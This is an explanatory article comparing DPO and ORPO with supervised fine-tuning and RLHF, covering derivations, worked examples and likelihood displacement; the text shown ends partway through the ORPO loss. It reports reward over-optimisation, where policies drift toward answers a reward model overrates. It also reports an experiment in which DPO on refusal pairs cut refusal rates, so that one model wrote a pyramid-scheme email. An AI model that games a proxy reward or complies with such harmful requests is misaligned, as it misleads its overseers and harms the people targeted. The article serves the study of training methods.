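# DPO and ORPO compared with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in a single round and in repeated self-training

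## Background: learning from examples, from comparisons and from rewards

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) are two methods for training a language model on comparisons. Each training item holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a judge preferred, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Both are post-training methods, which turn a pretrained model that can do little more than continue a text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are older methods with the same purpose. SFT raises the probability of example answers. In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. DPO was designed to pursue the goal of RL with the simplicity of supervised training, while ORPO includes the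 comparison in SFT. All four methods change the probability that the model gives to an answer.

### The probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a complete answer is the product of these per-token probabilities. Such a product soon becomes vanishingly small, so training code works with logarithms, which turn it into a sum:

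log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, y₁ is its first token and π is the model. If the four tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.25, the answer has probability 0.09 and log-probability −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 − 1.39 = −2.41. Longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities. An answer of 200 tokens with probability 0.8 each has a log-probability of about −45, although no single token is surprising. Length therefore complicates any method that compares answers by their log-probabilities.

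The letter π comes from reinforcement learning, where it stands for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. "Policy" means the language model being trained in the literature on post-training. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt and the tokens so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished answer as the trajectory.

### Learning from examples

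SFT needs prompts with good answers to them, written by people or by a stronger model. The loss for an example is the negative log-probability of its answer:

L_SFT = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t. The four-token answer above has a loss of 2.41. More than half of that comes from the last token, which has the lowest probability under the model and the strongest effect on the update. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, raising the probability of the example's token lowers the combined probability of the others.

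SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. In practice, developers mask out the prompt during SFT, so that the model learns to produce answers and not user questions, and they use a lower learning rate (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

The weakness of SFT is that it imitates everything in its examples alike. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and explained why a low loss need not mean a good summary. The loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and poor examples influence the model as much as good ones. In training, the model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own, and an early slip can lead to passages unlike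 any it has practised on. One could add that the loss never marks an answer as bad.

### Learning from comparisons

A comparison supplies that missing mark and is easier to get than an ideal answer. Most people can tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write a third that beats both. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in its chapter on preference data, gives this asymmetry as a core reason why the approach works, for human and AI judges alike. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, also notes that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

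The summarisation work gave early evidence that training on comparisons can make a model's output better than the examples it learned from. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons and trained on them using the method described below. Human judges preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times as large. Part of the gain came from length, because the models had learned to write longer summaries. After controlling for length, judges still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

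To train on comparisons one needs a rule that connects "A beat B" to a number. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a reward of 4.2 has no meaning on its own.

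Real judgments fit this rule only loosely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that two labelers looking at the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time. (The similarity to the 73% above is a coincidence. If two people independently pick the better answer with probability 0.84, they agree 73% of the time, and 0.84 corresponds to a score difference of about 1.7.) According to *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with Lambert's book, preferences also drift during labeling, depend on framing and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible to reproduce by giving each answer a single score. A preferred answer is also only better than the other answer in its pair, and both may be wrong.

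### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The classic way to use comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT established the standard form of its three stages, and researchers still define later methods by which of those stages they keep.

In the first stage, SFT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations written by contractors. The loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one pass through the data, but human ratings kept improving with more passes, and the team trained for sixteen. This suggests that SFT loss can be a misleading measure of quality.

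In the second stage the team trained a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model whose output layer gives way to a single score. Its loss on a pair is the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability that the winner wins:

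L_RM = − log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

with y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one. If the reward model scores the winner one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it has the pair the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31. Pairs from one ranking are closely related, and when the team shuffled them all together as independent items, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same batch element cured this.

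The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers sampled from the policy. If an answer has log-probability −40 under the policy and −45 under the reference model, it is about 150 times more likely under the policy. With β = 0.1, this answer's penalty is 0.5, which reduces a reward of 2.0 to 1.5. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

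Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for this term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters because the reward model only approximates the judges' preferences. Its scores become unreliable on text far from its training data, and optimisation will push the policy towards answers whose scores are too high. Lambert lists the symptoms as repeated text, sudden switches of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in absurd answers.

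In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first model. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. The penalty slows this over-optimisation, and a higher β reduces it at a given distance from the reference model, but the reward model is still only a learned proxy for the real goal.

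Where an automatic check exists, developers can do without a reward model. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run tests on a piece of code, and the outcome, called a verifiable reward, replaces the reward model's score. Developers now combine these approaches. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used SFT on about a million examples, then DPO on about a million preference pairs, then RL with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. In the lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) dates DPO's dominance among open models to 2024, the rise of verifiable rewards to 2025 and the shift toward training agents to 2026.

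### PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO, the two RL algorithms in common use, both work by sampling answers and scoring them. Choosing a token is a discrete step, so training code cannot differentiate the reward back through it as it would an ordinary loss. Instead, it changes the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to the answer's advantage, which is how far its reward was above or below the expected reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) explains that subtracting a baseline, such as this expected reward, makes the gradient estimates much less noisy. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline.

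Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value network, which is usually another copy of the language model. It predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, so that PPO can compute a separate advantage for every token. PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy, using the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the answer. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once this ratio rises above 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage does so once the ratio falls below 0.8. With a learned reward, a PPO run involves four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network.

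Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeekMath, drops the value network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and all tokens in the answer share it. Say two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, it gets +2.65. If all answers succeed or all fail, their rewards are equal and the policy can't learn from comparing them. Lambert notes a dispute over dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. Some researchers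 regard this as a bias to remove, though a rare success on a hard problem may be a signal worth emphasizing.

### Offline and on-policy data

PPO and GRPO generate their training answers during training, while SFT, DPO and ORPO can all run on a dataset prepared in advance. Two pairs of terms describe this difference, and writers often confuse them. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current policy; off-policy data come from any other source, such as a person, another model or an old checkpoint. Offline training uses answers generated once, before it starts, and online training generates new ones at every update. Zhao and colleagues point out that the first pair concerns where the answers came from and the second whether the dataset stays fixed.

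Suppose a developer samples 50,000 pairs of answers from an SFT model, has a judge rank the answers in each pair, and runs DPO starting from that same model. The run is offline throughout, because the pairs are fixed before training starts. The data are on-policy at the first update, but by the thousandth the policy has changed and would write different answers, so the same data are now off-policy.

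In practice, people use the term "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert observes that they apply it to preference data when the answers come from the same family of models. Even PPO and GRPO usually train on slightly stale answers, because large systems generate text and update weights in parallel. Iterative training, which generates new answers once per round, and semi-online training, which does so every few updates, fall between fully offline and fully online training.

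Off-policy answers can show the model behavior that it would rarely or never produce on its own. With on-policy answers, the feedback addresses the model's current mistakes, which may not appear in a dataset of other models' answers.

The table lists what each method needs. DPO trains on preference pairs, using a loss that includes the reference model. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model.

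| Method | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reference model | Source of reward | Fresh samples during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes | No | No | None | No |
| DPO | Usually, for an SFT stage beforehand | Yes | Yes | None beyond the pairs | Optional |
| ORPO | The chosen answers serve as examples | Yes | No | None beyond the pairs | Optional |
| RL (PPO or GRPO) | Usually, for an SFT stage beforehand | Only to train a reward model | Yes, where the objective has a KL term | Reward model or automatic check | Yes |

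## Training a model with DPO

DPO trains a model towards the same objective as RLHF by minimising a loss on preference pairs. For any reward function, a simple formula gives the best policy under that objective. The formula can also be inverted to give a reward function for any policy. A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to comparisons, much as they would fit a reward model, and skip the RL stage.

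### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Take one prompt x and suppose that every answer y has a known reward r(x, y). RLHF seeks the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over answers sampled from π, so they fit into one expectation. Reversing the sign and dividing by β turns the problem into minimising

E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β]

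Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the expression in brackets is the logarithm of a ratio: π(y | x) divided by π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The divisor is the answer's reference probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Over all answers these products do not add up to one, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their total,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

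produces a distribution, π*. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x), the partition function, does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the optimum is π* itself:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy reweights the reference model's answers by their rewards, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. RL researchers knew this result before DPO, and Lambert works through the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6*. If one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's and β is 0.1, the ratio of their probabilities rises by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. With β = 1, the factor is only about 1.2.

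Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ answers of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so β log Z(x) is the same in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction:

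P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log (π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The remaining terms are log-probabilities of particular answers, which are easy to compute. Put the trainable policy π in place of the unknown π*, take the negative logarithm, and the result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO = − log σ(β log (π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

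The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss L_RM, but it uses the implicit reward, β log (π / π_ref), in place of a separate network's score. The implicit reward is positive when an answer is more likely under the model being trained than under the reference model, and negative when it is less likely. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

In theory, a DPO policy can express any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can, even though DPO leaves out Z(x). If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of such equivalent reward functions has exactly one member of the form β log (π / π_ref).

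### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

The equivalence rests on four assumptions:

- The judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward function.
- The reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, and β is positive.
- The policy can represent π*. The derivation searches over all distributions, while a real network can reach only some of them.
- The pairs contain enough information to determine the rewards of all answers, and training finds the minimum of the loss.

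Real preference datasets usually hold one pair per prompt, with a single verdict on which answer is better. If many judges had voted on a pair and 73% had chosen the same answer, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 1.0 and would rise beyond it. With a single verdict, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the data put no limit on the margin.

Lambert describes the final KL divergence in DPO as static because the dataset and β fix it in advance, whereas RL applies its penalty to fresh samples from the policy throughout training. This is accurate for the ideal solution, but in an actual run the learning rate and the number of updates also determine how far the policy moves. The DPO loss involves only the answers in the dataset, so the probabilities of all other answers can change without directly affecting it.

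### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

∇L_DPO = − β · w · (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)), where w = σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w))

and r̂ is the implicit reward. Training steps go against the gradient, so the first term in brackets pushes the chosen answer's probability up, exactly as in SFT, and the second pushes the rejected answer's probability down. The weight w measures how wrongly the implicit rewards rank the pair. It is 0.5 at the start, when both are zero. If the rejected answer leads by 2 points, w is 0.88. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, w is 0.12, and at 5 points it is below 0.01. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly thus fade out of the update, and training concentrates on the rest. These include pairs with a wrong label, which keep a high weight for as long as the policy resists them.

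(An appendix to the DPO paper prints the two implicit rewards in w the wrong way round, which would give the most weight to correctly ranked pairs. The main text has the right form.)

Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight matters. Their baseline, unlikelihood training, raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. When summarizing Reddit posts, the resulting model mostly repeated the word "when", dozens of times in a row. A log-probability can fall without limit, and this baseline keeps lowering the rejected answer's just as strongly after the pair is in the right order.

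### The experiments of 2023

The same paper tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large continued the opening words of film reviews, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and had the classifier rank them, which gave six pairs per opening. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO used the classifier's scores as its reward. Both methods have the same objective, so the gap reflects how well each run optimised it.

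For summarisation, the team started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT, and used the comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always writes its most likely next token. At higher temperatures PPO's results could drop to the level of the base model, while DPO's fell less. Further SFT on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the model, which suggests that the rejected summaries carried much of the useful information.

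People also compared DPO and PPO summaries directly and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 responses. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary in 54% of cases when asked which was better and more concise, but in 47% when asked only which covered the important points better. Two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time. The evidence that DPO matched PPO was good, but DPO's lead was small and depended on the judge. The gap was wider on news articles, which neither model had trained on. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO.

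The dialogue task used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. No suitable SFT model existed, so the team trained one on the preferred answers. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's preferred answers. It did about as well as, or better than, sampling 128 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score. The task provides little evidence about PPO, because the one public PPO model the team tried did no better than the base model, and they used the best-of-128 method as a proxy for PPO. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, notes that several later comparisons put RL slightly ahead of DPO.

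### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38. The rejected answer is then about 7.4 times more likely. Training starts with the policy identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Every DPO run that begins this way has the same initial loss, whatever its data, so a different value points to a bug.

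Now compare two possible outcomes of training:

| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | −35 | −43 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Outcome B | −42 | −50 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

The chosen answer becomes about 150 times more likely in outcome A, as one would expect from training on it, but 7.4 times less likely in outcome B. The loss is the same for both because B is A with 7 subtracted from both log-probabilities, which leaves their difference unchanged. The margin grows in B only because the rejected answer's log-probability falls further than the chosen answer's.

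The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so in outcome B other answers must have gained the probability that these two lost. Those answers may be close paraphrases of the chosen answer or answers that no judge has compared with any other.

### Likelihood displacement

Outcome B is common in practice. Lambert shows a 1-billion-parameter Olmo run in which the margin widens while the log-probability of the chosen answers drifts down. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report the effect. It is usually called likelihood displacement, a term from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss also falls. The paper calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the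 chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier work attributed the fall in the chosen answer's probability to limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples, long answers or the preceding SFT stage. To show that none of these is necessary, Razin and colleagues used one-token answers and a single prompt per run, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After a short SFT stage, they ran 100 steps of DPO with β = 0.1 on one pair, such as "No" preferred over "Never", and repeated this with ten different prompts for each model. In the pairs they report, the probability of the chosen token fell by 0.21 to 0.96 at some point in training.

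When the preferred answer lost probability, the words that gained it depended on the pair. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but raised the probability of the same word with different spacing or capitals. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes".

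These figures are the largest falls between any two steps, and the worst effects could be brief. In all eight stable OLMo-1B runs, "Yes" was among the three tokens whose probability had risen most by step 5. By step 25, the tokens with the largest gains were variants of "no". Training can therefore push probability towards the opposite of the chosen answer, but the shift may not last.

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. It condenses the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and compares this with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction removes most of the meaning the two words share, so what remains may have little to do with negation. Training then raises the score of any token whose vector points in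 that direction, which can include "Yes".

Longer answers add a further effect, since a similar chosen and rejected answer also produce similar hidden embeddings along the way. Pushing one down then drags the other down with it. From this analysis Razin and colleagues derived a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and the rejected answer, and the angle brackets stand for their inner product. A higher score should mean more displacement. The team tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs with ratings from language models, by training on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. The probability of the chosen answers fell more when the pairs had higher scores, and it rose with the lowest-scoring pairs. Two answers can be worded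 differently and still have similar hidden embeddings, and the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a more obvious measure of similarity, did not predict displacement.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) connects displacement to the missing Z(x). Cancelling Z(x) makes DPO practical, but it also removes the only term that involved all the other answers. In the paper's example, there are three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the dataset says only that B is better than A. Training can lower the probabilities of both A and B, which raises the probability of C even though nobody has judged it.

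Their measurements also help explain why DPO often improves a model while making the chosen answers less likely. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probabilities of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5, but in each answer the token that fell most had typically dropped by about 10. A drop that large in one token makes the whole answer about 20,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write nearly everything else in it.

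### When a model trained to refuse starts to comply

The most serious known case of displacement occurred in safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance. Refusals ranked above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. Because both models already refused most harmful requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

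One pass of DPO made both Gemma and Llama less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Before training, Llama twice refused, in almost the same words, to write an email drawing retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training on that pair of refusals, it wrote the email. The data did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the change.

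The size of the effect may be partly due to the learning rate. The team used 5 × 10⁻⁶, the highest rate at which training remained stable and five times the default in the original DPO paper. But the situation is common, because sampling pairs from a model that already behaves well produces many pairs of similar, acceptable answers.

The team tried two remedies. One was to add an SFT term on the chosen answers:

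L = L_DPO − α log π(y_w | x)

This restores the upward push that the DPO loss does not guarantee. In the worked example, it makes outcome A better than outcome B by 7α. The other remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, which left fewer than 20 pairs. Training on "gold" pairs from the benchmark's human-labelled answers served as a comparison. Each gold pair had one refusal and one compliant answer, drawn from a range of models.

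| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Sharp fall |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rise, larger than with the SFT term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |

Both remedies worked, and filtering worked better, although it barely reduced the displacement in Gemma. With the filtered pairs, the chosen refusals still lost a lot of probability, but that probability evidently went to other refusals. The model learns the difference between refusing and complying from a pair that contains one of each, whereas two refusals teach it a difference in wording. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

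### Whether the remedies help elsewhere

For general chat, the evidence suggests the opposite. Two studies from 2026 trained models on UltraFeedback and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their answers to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model. Both studies tested the SFT term and DPOP, a variant of DPO that subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the policy gives the chosen answer a lower probability than the reference model does. With a penalty weight of 5, outcome B in the worked example would have a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693, the same as before training. Outcome A would not change.

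The first three columns below come from Im and colleagues, and the last comes from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The figures are length-adjusted win rates in percent. The two studies had different set-ups, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT | LLaMA-3-8B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
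| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| DPOP | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs that a CHES filter kept | – | – | – | 8.1 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 | – |
| MixDPO | – | – | – | 14.4 |

Plain DPO beat DPO with an SFT term, DPOP and the filter on every model. A likely reason is that the chosen answers in UltraFeedback are better than the rejected ones but may be worse than what a good chat model already writes. An SFT term pulls the policy towards these chosen answers, and Pang and colleagues found that SFT on them alone cut the win rate of LLaMA-3-8B from 3.7% to 0.3%. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the effect of the SFT term was mixed. Plain DPO lowered Mistral's average score by 2.8 points, while DPO with the SFT term raised it by 3.9. On OLMo, plain DPO lowered the average by 1.6 points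 and DPO with the SFT term lowered it by 4.9.

Two newer methods did better than plain DPO, though so far mainly in their inventors' own tests. N-DPO, from Im and colleagues, adds a penalty when the combined probability of the two answers, corrected for length, moves away from its starting value in either direction. The chosen answer can then gain roughly only as much as the rejected answer loses. MixDPO, from Pang and colleagues, trains with DPO on the pairs with a clear difference in rating, then with SFT on the chosen answers of the 7,387 pairs with the closest ratings. Its gain depends heavily on how many pairs are used for SFT. The win rate was 6.5% with about 18,700 pairs and 3.8% with about 30,700, both below plain DPO.

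Razin and colleagues suspected that displacement is mostly benign in general instruction-following and needs no correction there, and later results fit that view. An SFT term or a filter makes most sense where a small change in wording can reverse the meaning of an answer, as with refusals, and where the chosen answers are good enough to imitate. CHES scores also take time to compute. For 60,000 pairs on eight H100 processors, Pang and colleagues needed 50 minutes to compute the scores and 40 minutes to train the model.

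### Running DPO

A single round of DPO takes four steps:

1. Train the model with SFT, so that it can already produce answers of the kind in the pairs.
2. Keep a frozen copy as the reference model. (In repeated training, the developer must also decide whether to replace this copy between rounds.)
3. For each pair, add up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens, without the prompt, under the policy and under the reference model. The reference values never change, so one can compute them once in advance, which saves memory.
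4. Compute the loss, update the policy and repeat, usually for one or two passes through the data.

The derivation works for any reference model that gives all answers some probability, but the choice matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that wrote the answers in the pairs as the reference. If that model is not available, they first run SFT on the chosen answers and use the result as both the reference and the starting point. Without this step, the reference model may give both answers very low probabilities, and the pairs carry little information about the text that the policy writes.

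β determines how much the policy must change to achieve a given margin. For a margin of 1.0, the gap between the two log-probabilities must shift by 2 when β is 0.5, by 10 when β is 0.1 and by 100 when β is 0.01. A small β therefore permits large changes and makes over-optimisation more likely. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the KL constraint of RLHF remains in the loss only through the reference model. The original experiments used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while Pang and colleagues used 0.01 for all their DPO runs. Lambert finds β easier to tune in DPO than in online RL but stresses that the best value depends on the model and the data.

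DPO needs a much lower learning rate than SFT. According to Lambert, DPO came out in May 2023, but it took people until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked, including unexpectedly low learning rates. The original default was a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, reached by a gradual increase from zero over the first 150 steps, with 64 pairs per batch. Pang and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for LLaMA-3-8B and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral-7B, with 128 pairs per batch. The SFT stage of both models had used 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 20 times the DPO rate for LLaMA-3-8B and 100 times the rate for Mistral-7B.

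The loss alone is not enough to judge a run, since outcomes A and B have the same loss. It is better to record the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers separately, preferably on held-out pairs as well. A negative value for the chosen answers is a direct sign of displacement. With β = 0.1, a value of −0.2 means that their log-probability has dropped by 2 on average.

Most training code also reports an accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. It is easy to misread because a pair can count as correct while the rejected answer is still more likely than the chosen one. In the worked example, if the chosen answer's log-probability rises from −40 to −39.5 and the rejected answer's falls from −38 to −38.5, the margin is positive, but the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely.

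Statistics on the pairs can't show which other answers have gained probability. In the refusal experiment, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 59 points in Gemma's plain DPO run and 46 in the filtered run, but refusals became rarer in the plain run and more common in the filtered one. To notice the difference, a developer has to sample answers to the prompts where a wrong answer would do the most harm, both before and after training, and read or score them.

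## Training a model with ORPO

ORPO combines SFT and preference training in a single loss. One term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The other compares the chosen answer with the rejected one and usually has a small weight. This resembles DPO with an added SFT term, but ORPO has no reference model and was designed for pretrained models that have had no SFT. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) starts from the question of what happens to the rejected answers when a model trains only on the chosen ones.

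### What SFT does to rejected answers

"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" reports an experiment in which OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, was fine-tuned only on the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues had also used. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together during training. The rejected answers ended up about as likely as the chosen ones, and sometimes more likely.

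Hong and colleagues argue that rejected answers become more likely during SFT because the loss has no term that penalizes them. Raising the probability of one token does always take probability from the others. But a rejected answer shares much with the chosen answer to the same prompt, such as the topic, conversational tone and ordinary grammar. Learning these from the chosen answer probably makes the rejected answer more likely too, and this outweighs the effect of the few places where the two differ in quality.

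SFT therefore moved the model towards dialogue without teaching it which replies people preferred. ORPO keeps this shift and adds a mild penalty to teach the model those preferences.

### The loss

ORPO does not use the probability of a whole answer. It uses the average log-probability per token, turned back into a number between 0 and 1:

P(y | x) = exp((1/m) · Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎))

where m is the number of tokens in the answer. P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The four-token answer in the background section has a probability of 0.09 and a P of 0.55. An answer of 200 tokens with probability 0.8 each has a P of 0.8.

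The odds of an answer are P divided by 1 − P, so a P of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and a P of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The odds ratio compares the two answers in a pair:

odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x)), OR = odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)

The full loss is

L_ORPO = − log P(y_w | x) − λ · log σ(log OR)

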